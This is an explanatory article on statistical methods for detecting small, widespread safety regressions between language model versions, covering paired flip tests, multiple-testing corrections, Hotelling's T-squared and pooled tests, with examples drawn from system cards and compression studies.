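# Statistical tests for many small, simultaneous safety regressions across evaluation categories

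## How can a model get less safe in many categories without any one of them showing it?

Developers of large language models test each new version for safety before they release it. A safety evaluation consists of items, which are single test prompts or scenarios. Each item belongs to a category, which covers one kind of harm or behaviour, such as hate speech or self-harm. A grader, often another language model, marks each answer safe or unsafe, and a category's score is the share of its answers marked safe.

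A regression is a true fall in that share from the old model to the new one (statisticians also use the word for fitting a curve to data). A measured score only estimates the true share, and it varies by chance whether a category has ten items or a few hundred. Developers therefore check each category separately for a fall larger than chance would readily produce, and report any smaller fall as "not statistically significant". A new model can therefore become less safe overall through falls in many categories that are each too small for these checks to detect. Tests for this situation use the results from all the categories together.

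### The GPT-5.5 system card

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model. The first table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (23 April 2026) is a typical case. It compares the new model with its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, in nine categories of disallowed content. OpenAI deliberately built the prompt set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models behave in everyday use.

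| Category | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.971 | 0.979 | +0.8 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 1.000 | 0.993 | −0.7 |
| Harassment | 0.790 | 0.822 | +3.2 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.925 | −7.5 |
| Hate | 0.943 | 0.868 | −7.5 |
| Self-harm | 0.987 | 0.959 | −2.8 |
| Violence | 0.831 | 0.846 | +1.5 |
| Sexual | 0.933 | 0.925 | −0.8 |
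| Sexual/minors | 0.966 | 0.941 | −2.5 |

Six scores fell and three rose. OpenAI concluded that the new model performs on par with the old one and that "for most categories, regressions are not statistically significant". It did not say which regressions were significant, and it gave no item counts with the table, so an outsider cannot redo the test.

OpenAI traced the drop in the hate score to requests to translate text that contained disallowed content. Its policies permit such translations, so the grader had marked acceptable answers as unsafe. The extremism score fell by just as much, but OpenAI gave no similar explanation for it. Scores fell by an average of 1.8 points across the nine categories, or 1.1 points excluding hate.

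If each score were independently as likely to rise as to fall, six or more of the nine would fall about a quarter of the time, so six falls are weak evidence of a real decline. But the same card has two more tables of this kind. On prompts that combine text and images, GPT-5.5 scored lower in all four categories, by 0.3 to 1.2 points, and OpenAI again called the regressions minor and not significant. In simulated long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, it scored lower in all three, by 0.4, 0.4 and 4.0 points. That makes 13 falls out of 16. On the same assumption, at least that many would occur about once in 94 tries (for 12 out of 15, without hate, about once in 57). This figure deserves little weight because the three tables were picked after the fact, self-harm appears in all of them, and a count of falls ignores their size. Still, judging the sixteen scores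 one at a time cannot detect this kind of pattern.

OpenAI's system cards from other months use similar wording. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports "light regressions" on harassment, hateful language and sexual content, and warns that OpenAI's measurements on live users had wide error bars because bad responses are rare and the trials were small. *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names two statistically significant improvements and says that minor regressions on erotic images "had low statistical significance". *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, says the same of regressions on hate in image inputs. Its appendix repeats the remark for two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol on extremism and GPT-6 Luna on sexual content involving minors and on self-harm among users under 18. OpenAI does acknowledge larger regressions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*,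 by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted those two models' refusal boundaries after observing regressions in resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its refusals.

Small losses can also add up from one version to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists scores for erotic content in image inputs of 0.999 for GPT-5.1 Thinking, then 0.998, 0.990, 0.987 and, for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.986. OpenAI described the minor image-input regressions at each of the last three steps as not significant or of low significance. Over the whole series, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.1% to 1.4%. (GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna later improved significantly on this evaluation.) Testing each step separately can miss a gradual decline across versions, just as testing each category separately can miss a small decline across many categories.

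### Flips and p-values

When both models answer the same items, each item has one of four outcomes: both answers safe, both unsafe, or one of each in either order. An item on which the two models get different scores is a flip. A downward flip goes from safe to unsafe, an upward flip from unsafe to safe. The items on which the models agree drop out of the comparison, because the change in a category's score is simply

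(upward flips − downward flips) / n,

where n is the number of items in the category.

A flip can happen even when the model has not changed, because language models usually choose their answers at random, and the same model may give a safe answer today and an unsafe one tomorrow. A test therefore has to check whether downward flips outnumber upward flips by more than chance would explain. The null hypothesis for a category is that its rate of safe answers has not changed, so a flip is as likely to go up as down. The global null hypothesis is that this is true of every category at once.

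The p-value measures how poorly the data fit the null hypothesis. Since the concern is a loss of safety, the natural choice is a one-sided p-value, which is the probability of at least as many downward flips as the testers observed if the null hypothesis is true. If a category has m flips, b of them downward, each flip is a fair coin toss under the null hypothesis, so the p-value is the probability of b or more heads in m tosses. The psychologist Quinn McNemar published the idea in 1947, with a formula for larger samples that compares (b − c)² / (b + c) with a chi-squared distribution, where c is the number of upward flips. The coin-toss version is exact and suits small counts better.

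The number of items behind the extremism score is missing, but it can be guessed from the published scores. OpenAI's April and July cards include scores of 0.925, 0.962, 0.981 and 1.000 for that category, and the smallest number of items that yields all four after rounding is 53. If there are 53 items and OpenAI scored each of them once, GPT-5.4 Thinking was safe on all of them and GPT-5.5 was unsafe on four. With four downward flips and no upward ones, the p-value is (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, or 0.0625, so the fall of 7.5 points is not significant at the customary threshold of 0.05. With 106 items, which would fit the printed scores equally well, the same fall would mean eight downward flips and a p-value of 1/256. Significance therefore depends on the number of items at least as much as on the size of the fall, so a significance result is not very informative without the item count.

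### Why the same items give a smaller error

A developer could also ignore the pairing and treat the two scores as two separate rates, as if each model had answered a different set of prompts. This is valid on average but usually wasteful. Let d and u be the probabilities that an item flips down or up, and let s₁ and s₂ be the old and the new model's rates of safe answers. The variance of the measured change, which is the square of its standard error, is

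- with pairing: [d + u − (d − u)²] / n
- without pairing: [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / n

Suppose an old model is safe on 90% of items and a new one on 88%, with 6% of items changing from safe to unsafe and 4% changing from unsafe to safe. With ten items, the standard error of the difference is 10 percentage points with pairing and 14 without, so the unpaired comparison needs nearly twice as many items for the same precision. Pairing helps because some prompts are hard for both models and others are easy for both. Comparing the models item by item cancels most of this variation, while comparing their overall rates counts it as noise in both.

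Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, made this case for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). He recommended that developers routinely report paired differences, because they improve precision using item scores that already exist. The gain depends on the correlation between the two models' scores, which he put at roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for leading models on popular benchmarks. In the example above, the correlation is about 0.5.

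Pairing brings no benefit when the two models share no failures, because there is nothing to cancel. This is true of the extremism score if the old model never fails. On the same assumed counts, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two separate rates, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.059, almost the same as the paired 0.0625. Pairing also helps little when failures are very rare. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also simulated deployment by taking past ChatGPT conversations, having the new model rewrite the last answer, and estimating how often the new answers broke its rules. It used Fisher's test to compare the new model's rates with the old model's. In a footnote about a related check, which compared simulated rates with real ones, OpenAI conceded that ignoring the pairing may make its intervals too wide, but added that paired intervals "did not seem to meaningfully change the borders".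 That is plausible at rates of a few violations per ten thousand answers. Pairing is worth keeping on a benchmark of hard prompts, where both models fail on one item in ten or more.

### False alarms, missed regressions and the Bonferroni correction

A test's size is the probability that it raises an alarm when the null hypothesis is true, and its power is the probability that it raises one when a given regression is real. Testers choose the size, customarily 5%, by setting the threshold for the p-value. The power then depends on the number of items, how often items flip, and how large the regression is. A test with low power will nearly always return "not significant" whether or not the model has regressed, so that result carries almost no information.

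Testing many categories makes false alarms much more frequent. A developer who runs 200 tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, should expect ten false alarms on average from a model that has not changed. In its simulation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested each kind of violation separately at a significance threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for the number of tests. With ten independent categories and no real changes, that policy would produce at least one false alarm 65% of the time. OpenAI found two significant changes: violations of its rules on sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and disallowed mental health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. A lenient threshold is defensible for picking out changes to examine more closely, but it means that one or two significant results may be false alarms.

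The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted size by the number of tests and compares every p-value with the result. For 200 categories and an overall size of 5%, the threshold for each category is 0.05/200 = 0.00025. This works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, and 200 × 0.00025 = 0.05. The categories don't have to be independent, which is a large part of why the correction is popular.

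How much the correction reduces the chance of detecting a regression depends on how the damage is spread across categories. A change is sparse if a few categories changed a lot, and dense if many changed a little. The GPT-5.6 card reports a change that is close to sparse. On gore, GPT-5.5 scored 0.800, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.708 and the smallest model of the new family, GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.585, while most of Sol's other scores rose or barely moved. OpenAI named gore as the exception to otherwise similar performance, and the drop is easy to see without a refined method. A strict threshold can still catch a loss that large if the category has enough items, but in a dense change no single category has a loss that large. Testing 200 categories instead of nine makes detection harder still, because the threshold gets stricter and, for a given total number of prompts, each category has fewer items.

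### How thinly benchmarks spread their items

Nine categories are few. Researchers have built far more detailed benchmarks, in part because laws and company policies list harms in detail. Yi Zeng and colleagues went through eight government regulations and sixteen company policies to build AIR-Bench 2024. It has 5,694 prompts in 314 categories at its finest level, about 18 per category. SORRY-Bench, by Tinghao Xie and colleagues, also from 2024, measures whether models refuse unsafe requests in 44 categories, with 10 base prompts in each. (It also contains thousands of rewordings and translations, but these are variants of the same 440 prompts.)

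On benchmarks of this shape, the Bonferroni correction detects only drops so large that a developer would notice them without a statistical test. The smallest p-value that a category of n items can produce is (1/2)ⁿ, when every item flips downward. SORRY-Bench has 44 categories, so the threshold is 0.05/44, or 0.00114. Ten downward flips out of ten give 1/1024, or 0.00098, which just passes, but nine are not enough. A category therefore counts as a significant regression only if the old model was safe on all ten base prompts and the new one is unsafe on all ten. AIR-Bench has more prompts per category, about eighteen, but its threshold is stricter, at 0.05/314 or 0.00016. A category there needs at least thirteen downward flips to raise an alarm, even if none flip upward.

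### Two hundred categories with ten items each

An invented example that falls between these two benchmarks is enough to compare the tests. It has p = 200 categories (this p is not the p-value) with n = 10 items each, for a total of N = 2,000 items. Both models answer the same items, and the grader scores each answer safe or unsafe. On average, 10% of items flip, 6% from safe to unsafe and 4% from unsafe to safe. The regression is real and perfectly dense, meaning that every category's true safety rate falls by 2 percentage points.

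This loss is too small to detect reliably within one category. Among ten items, we expect 0.6 downward flips and 0.4 upward flips, a net loss of 0.2. The standard deviation of the net loss under the null hypothesis is 1. The signal-to-noise ratio is the expected value of a test statistic under the regression divided by its standard deviation under the null hypothesis. Here it is 0.2, but a signal needs a ratio of about 2.5 to have a reasonable chance of being detected.

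The score table of such a model would look harmless. An exact calculation that treats the items as independent gives expected counts of about 69 categories with a lower score than before, 42 with a higher score and 89 with no change. If the model's safety had not changed, the expected counts would be 55 lower, 55 higher and 90 unchanged. A developer who scrolls through the 200 rows would see both gains and losses, nearly all of one or two items out of ten, and could reasonably report that the new model performs on par with the old one.

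Testing each category separately does not help, because the Bonferroni correction makes an alarm impossible, not just unlikely. With 200 categories, it lowers the p-value threshold to 0.00025. The worst result a ten-item category can show, ten downward flips out of ten, gives a p-value of 1/1024, almost four times that threshold. The test would therefore raise no alarm even if the new model failed every item in all 200 categories after the old model had passed them all. An alarm is possible with ten items per category only if there are 51 or fewer categories, and 200 categories would need at least twelve items each.

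Dropping the correction hardly changes the outcome. At a threshold of 0.05, a category needs at least five flips, all of them downward (1/32, or 0.031). With one flip expected in ten items, the probability of that is about 0.012% for a single category and 2.4% for at least one of the 200. The normal approximation, which most power calculations use, gives a power of about 7% per category. This is far too high, because counts this small take only a few values and most of them can never reach the threshold.

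Across all 2,000 items, however, the expected totals are 120 downward flips and 80 upward ones. A pooled test uses these totals and can detect an imbalance of that size fairly often.

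## What counts as one observation, and why does the classical multivariate test fail?

The totals of 120 downward and 80 upward flips are good evidence only if the 2,000 items are separate pieces of evidence, which statisticians call observations. Suppose a developer had written one prompt for each of the 200 categories and run each prompt ten times. This would also produce 2,000 results, but they would be much weaker evidence about the categories, because ten answers to one prompt have a lot in common. What counts as an observation depends on how the developer collected the scores and which claim the test is about.

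### Two layouts

It is convenient to write each score as a loss: 1 for a downward flip, −1 for an upward flip and 0 if the two models agree. In a separate-item design, each category has its own items, so an item yields a score for one category only. Most safety benchmarks have this layout, including AIR-Bench and the base prompts of SORRY-Bench. With three categories and two items in each, the data look like this:

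| Item | Hate | Self-harm | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate prompt 1 | 1 | | |
| Hate prompt 2 | 0 | | |
| Self-harm prompt 1 | | 0 | |
| Self-harm prompt 2 | | 1 | |
| Violence prompt 1 | | | −1 |
| Violence prompt 2 | | | 0 |

An observation is a single number, and the data are p small samples, one per category. The blank cells are not missing data, because a hate prompt has no self-harm score.

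In a repeated-suite design, each repetition yields a score for every category. A repetition can be a rerun of the whole suite with a new random seed. It can also be one base request, such as "write a persuasive leaflet", that the developer rewrites to fit every category. Here is a suite of ten items per category after two reruns, with the net loss in each cell:

| Repetition | Hate | Self-harm | Violence |
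|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

An observation is now a whole row, a vector of p numbers that may be correlated. For example, a leaflet format that gets past the model's refusals on hate may also get past them on violence.

Most published tests for many variables and few observations require the second table, because they come from fields where it arises naturally. Bai and Saranadasa (1996), in *Effect of High Dimension*, mention clinical trials that take many blood measurements from each patient. Lopes, Jacob and Wainwright (2011), in *A More Powerful Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection*, had in mind gene expression studies, which measure hundreds or thousands of genes in a few dozen samples.

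Separate items have no natural pairing across categories. An analyst could put the seventh hate prompt beside the seventh self-harm prompt and treat the row as a vector, but the order of the prompts is arbitrary, and shuffling the hate prompts would change every estimated correlation between hate and the other categories. These estimates are also unnecessary if the developer chose the items independently, because the correlations between category scores are then zero by design. For 200 categories, this leaves 200 variances to estimate, compared with 20,100 variances and covariances in the repeated-suite design. Items that share a template or a source are an exception, and they can distort the false alarm rate.

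### What a result generalises to

To interpret a p-value, one has to decide what would be new if the developer repeated the evaluation. There are three plausible choices.

| What would be new | The question | What the developer must collect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Is the new model less safe on requests of these kinds? | Many prompts per category |
| Answers only | Is it less safe on these exact prompts? | Several answers per prompt |
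| The training run | Does the new training method produce less safe models? | Several trained models per method |

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* treats the prompts as a random draw from a very large population of similar prompts. This is the natural choice for a safety benchmark, since ten self-harm prompts stand for all the ways users might raise the subject. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the total variance into data noise, which comes from the draw of prompts, and prediction noise, which comes from the randomness in the model's answers.

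Rerunning an evaluation on the same questions reveals only the prediction noise. In Wang's example, one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another 52, and each model gives the same answers every time. The second model therefore leads by two on every rerun. But each score would have a standard deviation of 5 across new samples of 100 questions, so the lead is weak evidence that the second model is better in general.

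Sometimes only the exact prompts matter, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test with public questions, or when a developer has promised to block a particular list of published jailbreaks. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know only about that model, but a researcher who claims that a new training method reduced safety needs several models trained with and without it. Scoring retrained models on the same prompts still doesn't measure the data noise, which is why Wang counts training seeds as a source of prediction noise.

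The grader also adds error. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), the variance due to the choice of grader and prompt wording does not shrink as items are added, so error bars that omit it become less trustworthy on larger benchmarks. Using the same grader for both models cancels part of this error, but not mistakes that fall mainly on one model's answers, as may have happened with the translation requests in OpenAI's hate category.

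### Why ten prompts stay ten prompts

A developer compares two models on a category of ten prompts, and each model always gives the same answer to a given prompt. Two prompts flip downward and none flips upward, so a one-sided coin-toss test gives a p-value of 1/4. If the developer runs the category 100 times, there are 200 downward flips. Treating them as separate observations gives a p-value of (1/2)²⁰⁰, even though the developer has learned nothing new about the category.

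Real models do vary their answers, so reruns help up to a point. Let V be the variance between prompts in the true rate of safe answers, W the average variance between answers to the same prompt, and K the number of answers per prompt. Miller's formula for the variance of a category's score is then

(V + W/K) / n.

Adding prompts shrinks both parts of the variance, while adding answers per prompt shrinks only the W part. In Miller's example, where prompt difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Two answers per prompt cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. Ten prompts therefore can't give a more precise estimate than thirty prompts with one answer each, no matter how many answers are sampled. Ten answers to each of ten prompts give the same precision as one answer to each of 25 prompts, and an analyst who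 counts them as 100 observations reports a standard error half as large as it should be.

How much reruns help depends on whether data noise or prediction noise is larger. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that prediction noise is usually larger in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. At that ratio, ten prompts with unlimited reruns could give as much precision as fifty or more prompts answered once each. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, averaging over answers roughly halved the error. These results are good reasons to rerun a small benchmark, since extra answers are usually easier to get than extra prompts. But neither benchmark measures safety, and the balance between the two kinds of noise may well be different for refusals. If a model nearly always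 refuses one request and nearly always grants another, there is little prediction noise for reruns to reduce.

Paraphrases have the same limitation as reruns, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. The rewordings in SORRY-Bench likewise add no observations.

### Hotelling's T-squared

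For repeated-suite data there is a classical test, which Harold Hotelling published in 1931. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the loss vectors from n repetitions and x̄ their average. The sample covariance matrix S is a p-by-p table with the variance of each category on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of categories elsewhere:

S = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ / (n − 1)

Hotelling's statistic is

T² = n x̄ᵀ S⁻¹ x̄,

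where S⁻¹ is the inverse of S. This is the one-sample form, which suits paired data because each vector is already a difference between two models. With a single category, T² is the square of the ordinary t-statistic, an average divided by its standard error. With several, it equals the largest squared t-statistic that any weighted sum of the categories can produce. If the data are normally distributed and no category has changed, T²(n − p) / (p(n − 1)) follows an F distribution with p and n − p degrees of freedom, so the test has exactly the stated size.

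The inverse makes T² account for correlation. Suppose two categories have standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If each shows an average loss of 0.3, T²/n is 0.1. If one loses 0.3 and the other gains 0.3, T²/n is 0.9, because the scores usually rise and fall together and opposite movements are harder to explain by chance. This is statistically sound, but it gives little weight to a loss shared by positively correlated categories, which is what a developer most wants to find.

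### Three categories and two repetitions

The two reruns in the table above are enough to break the test. Their loss vectors are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 3), and the average is (1, 1, 2). Subtracting the average leaves the deviations (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, 1). They are mirror images because deviations from an average always sum to zero. The formula for S then gives

| | Hate | Self-harm | Violence |
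|---|---|---|---|
| **Hate** | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| **Self-harm** | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Violence** | −2 | 2 | 2 |

The violence row is identical to the self-harm row, and the hate row is the self-harm row with the signs reversed. The matrix therefore has a determinant of zero and no inverse, so T² is undefined.

The test fails because some weighted sum of the categories has a sample variance of zero. For example, hate and self-harm together lost two items in each of the two reruns. Their sum has an average of 2 and a sample variance of 0, so calculating its t-statistic would require dividing by zero. Two repetitions are too few to show how much this sum varies. Such a sum exists whenever there are at least as many categories as repetitions, whether or not the model has regressed.

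Any n deviations that sum to zero can vary in at most n − 1 independent directions, and S has an inverse only if they vary in all p directions. The test therefore requires at least p + 1 repetitions. With 200 categories and ten repetitions, the data vary in at most nine directions, and the sample variance is zero in the other 191.

A developer with enough computing power could rerun the 2,000 prompts 201 times, generating about 400,000 answers per model. That would usually make S invertible, but the test's result would apply only to those prompts.

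### Too few repetitions to spare

T² still loses much of its power when there are barely enough repetitions to compute it. Bai and Saranadasa worked out its power for comparing two groups when the number of variables is a fixed fraction y of the degrees of freedom (n − 1 for paired data). Their formula implies that the signal-to-noise ratio is √(1 − y) times what it would be if the true covariances were known. For 200 categories, that factor is about a fifth with 210 repetitions and 71% with 401.

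They also ran simulations with 25 observations in one group, 20 in the other and 40 variables, giving y = 0.93. For uncorrelated normal data and a moderate difference between the groups, T² detected the difference in 13% of runs. A replacement test that omits the inverse and adds up squared differences detected it in 89%. With four variables and a difference of the same size on their scale, T² detected it in 65% of runs and the replacement in 75%.

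Their explanation is that S becomes a very poor estimate of the covariances long before it stops being invertible. Even when the true variance is the same in every direction, the largest variance in S is about 3.7 times the smallest at y = 0.1 and about 3,000 times the smallest at y = 0.93. Inverting S turns the smallest variances into the largest weights, so the directions in which the data happened to vary least dominate T².

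### Two repairs that keep the correlations

Adding a small constant to every variance before inverting the covariance matrix S can keep T² usable. *A regularized Hotelling's T2 test for pathway analysis in proteomic studies* (Chen, Paul and colleagues, 2012) introduced this version for sets of related proteins. It replaces S⁻¹ with (S + λI)⁻¹, where λ is a positive number called a ridge and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The new matrix always has an inverse, even with three categories and two repetitions.

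However, the result depends heavily on λ. For the two reruns above, the statistic is 9.7 with λ = 1 and 934 with λ = 0.01, so it can be interpreted only against a null distribution for the chosen λ. With a small λ the test stays close to Hotelling's, and with a very large λ it approaches Bai and Saranadasa's sum of squares. *An adaptable generalization of Hotelling's T^2 test in high dimension* (Li, Aue and colleagues, 2016) chooses λ from the data to maximise power, but the analyst must first specify what kinds of change to look for. Its thresholds are approximations for large n and p. The original method's R package obtains p-values by resampling, with 1,000 draws by default, according to RDocumentation. According to *Cauchy-Combined Hettmansperger-Randles Location Tests in High Dimensions* (2026), both the centring of the statistic and the automatic choice of λ can become unstable with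 heavy-tailed data.

Lopes and colleagues reduce the number of variables instead. They draw random weights, form k weighted sums of the p variables, and apply Hotelling's test to the sums. For normal data, the false positive rate is exactly the chosen level whatever the true correlations, and the test works best on average when k is about half the degrees of freedom. But the result depends on the random weights, so two analysts with the same data can reach opposite conclusions. *RAPTT* (2014), a later random-projection test, also has an exact false positive rate and works with any number of variables.

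The projection also discards a lot of signal. With ten repetitions, an analyst would reduce 200 categories to about four sums. If the categories are uncorrelated and equally variable, four random sums retain on average 2% of the squared length of the loss vector. The sums also have less noise, but a large-sample approximation puts their signal-to-noise ratio at only about a tenth of the ratio for a sum of squares over all 200 categories.

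Correlation can reverse this comparison. Lopes and colleagues measure correlation by an effective number of variables, which is 200 for uncorrelated categories of equal variance and about 4 if every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Projection does better once there are several times as many observations as effective variables. But this result assumes a change in a random direction. A uniform loss across positively correlated categories lies in the noisiest direction, and in the example with correlations of 0.5 the sum of squares would again do better.

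Both repairs are for the repeated-suite design. With separate items, the correlations are zero by design, and the repairs would use scarce data to estimate them.

### Which approximation suits ten items per category

Most tests for this setting take their thresholds from asymptotic theory, which describes what happens as the data grow without limit. The published results generally let the number of observations, n, and the number of variables, p, grow together. Li and colleagues assume that p/n converges to a constant. *Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) requires n to grow faster than the square root of p. *Two-Sample Behrens-Fisher Problem for High-Dimensional Data* (Feng, Zou and colleagues, 2015) lets p grow as fast as the square or the cube of n, depending on the scenario. Even there, n keeps growing, so the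 estimates of each category's average and variance eventually become precise.

A benchmark with ten items per category has a different limit because it grows by adding categories, so p increases while n stays at ten. The variance estimate for a single category therefore never improves. In the invented benchmark, each category has a 35% chance of no flips, so about 70 of the 200 would have an estimated variance of zero and a t-statistic of 0/0.

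Small errors in each category also accumulate. If the error is the same in each of p independent categories, the total error grows in proportion to p, but the noise in the total grows only with √p. For example, with normally distributed scores, n = 10 and no true change, a squared t-statistic averages 9/7 rather than the 1 expected under the large-sample approximation. The sum over 200 categories then averages about 257 instead of 200. The approximate threshold for a 5% false alarm rate is about 233, so the test would raise a false alarm roughly three times in four.

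Feng, Jiang and colleagues describe one statistic that subtracts the correct average, (n − 1)p/(n − 3), which is 257 here. But its formula still puts the standard deviation of the sum near 20, while the actual value with ten observations is about 33. By a normal approximation, this would make the false alarm rate about one in six.

Subtracting upward flips from downward flips in each category avoids both problems. If nothing has changed, the expected difference is exactly zero in every category. There is also no need to divide by a variance estimated from ten items. If the categories are independent and none dominates the total, the sum over all 200 is close to normal by the central limit theorem, even though each category's difference takes only a few values and is far from normal.

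## How can small losses in the same direction be added up?

The simplest method is to count flips across the whole benchmark, ignoring category. In the invented benchmark, this gives about 200 flips instead of one per category.

### The pooled test

The pooled test applies the exact McNemar test, the coin-toss calculation for a single category, to the totals. Let b be the number of downward flips over all categories and c the number of upward flips. If the items are independent, b has a binomial distribution under the global null hypothesis, with b + c tosses and a probability of 1/2. The one-sided p-value is again the probability of b or more heads:

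p-value = Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summed over k from b to b + c,

where C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to get k heads in b + c tosses. The categories can have different sizes and different flip rates, because the calculation takes the number of flips as given and uses only their direction.

Suppose the invented benchmark produces exactly its expected totals, 120 downward flips and 80 upward ones. The probability of 120 or more heads in 200 fair coin tosses is about 0.003, so the test raises an alarm. With 200 flips, it raises an alarm whenever at least 113 go down.

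The power depends on the signal-to-noise ratio. With d and u again the probabilities of a downward and an upward flip, the average loss per item is the drop in the safety rate, δ = d − u. Under the null hypothesis d equals u, so the paired variance per item reduces to the flip rate, f = d + u. Over N items, the expected net loss is Nδ and its standard deviation under the null hypothesis is √(Nf). Dividing one by the other gives

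signal-to-noise ratio = δ × √(N / f).

In the example, this is 0.02 × √(2,000 / 0.1), or 2.83, compared with 0.2 for a single category. The ratio is higher because adding up 200 categories multiplies the signal by 200 but the noise only by √200, or about 14.

For a test of size 5%, the power is approximately 1 − Φ(1.645 − 2.83) = 0.88, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The exact test has slightly less power, 0.86 with 200 flips, because flips come in whole numbers and a threshold of 113 makes the actual size 3.9%. The pooled test would usually detect a regression that the corrected category tests had no chance of detecting.

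### What flips add to the noise

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) derived the same formula in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* to study whether cheaper ways of running a language model reduce its accuracy. They point out that the size of a drop alone does not determine how easy it is to detect. If the safety rate in the invented benchmark still fell by 2 points but 20% of items flipped instead of 10%, the signal-to-noise ratio would be 2.0 and the power about 0.64. With 5% flips, the power would be 0.99. A developer therefore needs an estimate of the flip rate to work out how many items are required to detect a 2-point drop.

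Items on which the models agree add nothing to b or c, so removing them leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. For this reason, Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping items that are unlikely to flip. They ran one model ten times, with some randomness in its answers, on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. On 5,604 questions, the model was either right every time or wrong every time. Dropping such questions shrank the benchmark by more than 40% but kept 86% of the flips for one compressed version of the model and 89% for another.

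This saving is riskier for safety tests, because a new version may fail the very items that the old model always passes. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 1.000 on extremism, so a filter that drops such items could have removed the whole category before GPT-5.5 scored 0.925 on it. The filter suits small changes to one model better than a comparison between a model and its successor.

### Three tests on compressed models

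Kübler and colleagues propose two other tests to run alongside the pooled one. Their max-drop test is a maximum test, based on the category with the largest standardised loss. For a category with bᵢ downward and cᵢ upward flips, that loss is

zᵢ = (bᵢ − cᵢ) / √(bᵢ + cᵢ).

The analyst gets a p-value by simulating coin tosses, with the number of flips in each category held fixed, and counting how often the largest simulated z is at least as large as the observed one.

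The other test is Fisher's method, which combines the categories' p-values. It adds up −2 ln(pᵢ), where pᵢ is the one-sided p-value for category i, and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per category. It raises too few alarms when categories have few flips. The recommended rule is to raise an alarm if any of the three p-values is below the threshold. This can increase the false alarm rate from 5% to as much as 15%, by the Bonferroni argument.

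They tried the tests on two of Meta's Llama models and on Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral, as well as on a version of a third Llama model with many of its weights removed. Most of the altered versions used less precise numbers, which saves memory and time. The benchmark suite had six tasks with between 541 and 12,032 items each, 25,282 in all, although the researchers left out one task of 5,000 items for the larger Llama. These are some of the results:

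| Version | Change in accuracy (points) | Items that flipped | Pooled p | Max-drop p | Fisher p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, same command rerun | +0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Llama 8B, one graphics chip instead of eight | +0.01 | 2.4% | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Llama 8B, older chips | +0.14 | 2.7% | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Llama 8B, different software | +0.08 | 2.8% | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
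| Llama 8B, 8-bit floating-point model | +0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit cache | −0.79 | 9.0% | 0.00002 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit cache | −0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.076 |
| Mistral Small, 4-bit weights | −0.87 | 10.6% | 0.00001 | 0.008 | 0.00003 |

In theory, the first four versions compute exactly what the original model does, and the researchers had switched off random sampling. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of items still flipped, because tiny rounding errors can change which word comes next. In the plain rerun, 163 items flipped down and 168 flipped up, nearly all of them in a set of hard mathematics problems. None of the tests raised an alarm on any of the four versions. This is only weak evidence that the false alarm rate is low, since even a rule with a 15% rate would raise no alarm in four independent comparisons about half the time. The coin-toss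 argument is a better reason to trust the pooled test.

The cache in the table is a store of intermediate results that a model reuses as it writes. Storing it in 8-bit numbers lowered the smaller Llama's accuracy by 0.79 points, with 1,241 downward flips and 1,042 upward ones. All three tests detected this loss easily. The 8-bit floating-point version of the same model had almost as many flips, but 1,095 were downward and 1,106 upward, and no test raised an alarm. A limit on the total number of flips would have given the same result for both versions, although only one showed a loss.

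The result for the larger Llama is less secure. The 0.29-point drop came from 453 downward flips against 395 upward ones. The pooled and max-drop tests both gave p-values under 0.05, while Fisher's method did not. Kübler and colleagues count this as a detection and conclude that their tests can identify real losses of 0.3%. But dividing the 5% threshold by three, to allow for three tests, lowers it to 0.017, and both p-values are above that. They also examined 17 altered versions in total. The detection is therefore only suggestive unless we assume that the tester chose the pooled test and this version beforehand.

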